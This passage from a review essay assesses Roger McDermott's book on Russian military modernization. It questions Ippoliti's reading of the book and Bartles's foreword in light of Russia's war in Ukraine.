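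Ippoliti reads the book as concluding that Russia could use modern systems well only in limited operations, because its command system lacked the depth for large-scale combat, and he says Russia's struggles in Ukraine prove McDermott's point that modernization was "uneven and incomplete". This reading fits the chapters on command and much of the chapter on Syria, but it leaves out much of what McDermott says elsewhere. In the chapter on hypersonic missiles, he writes that Russia's return as a leading military power is "clear from its successful military modernization", and he opens the chapter on electronic warfare by describing a "modernized, compact and combat capable military". The Jamestown Foundation wrote in the opening paper of the series that Russia was "well on the path" to a fuller networked capability. A reader who relied on these passages would have expected Russia to perform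 much better in Ukraine in 2022.

Ippoliti is also too generous in saying that McDermott had no chance to review his assessment after the invasion, since the comments on jamming show that he had some. McDermott argues in the preface against judging the reform only by the war in 2022, but he did not revisit the more confident chapters in light of it.

The book seems to have drawn few other reviews, perhaps partly because the field is small. McDermott thanks thirteen specialists, including Dmitry Adamsky, Dara Massicot and Bettina Renz, for comments on drafts, so several of the people best qualified to review the book had already helped with it.

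### Bartles's warning against early judgment

Bartles wrote the foreword in the first months of the war, when many commentators had decided that the Russian army was inept. He thought this judgment was premature. A video of a broken-down convoy might show a general failure or an isolated one, and most of the available information came from sources friendly to Ukraine. He also distinguished the quality of the army from the quality of the plan. If Russia's leaders expected little resistance, they probably sent too few troops and attacked in too many places at once, which would have hurt even a good army.

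This was sensible advice in the spring of 2022, and Bartles was right that the Russian military would adapt. But a bad plan explains the failure to take Kyiv much better than it explains the years of fighting that followed. Bartles gives the example of General Donn Starry, whose study of the 1973 Yom Kippur War shaped American doctrine but began only in 1977. By late 2026, more time than that had passed since the invasion, enough to judge the main outcome, though secrecy is still a reason for caution about details such as how Russian command software performed.

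Bartles also argued against measuring Russia's modernization only by Western standards, because Russia was pursuing a different idea of war. That is reasonable, but it does not help his case much, because the idea he describes is Slipchenko's. By that idea, a long ground war of attrition is an even clearer failure than it is by Western standards.
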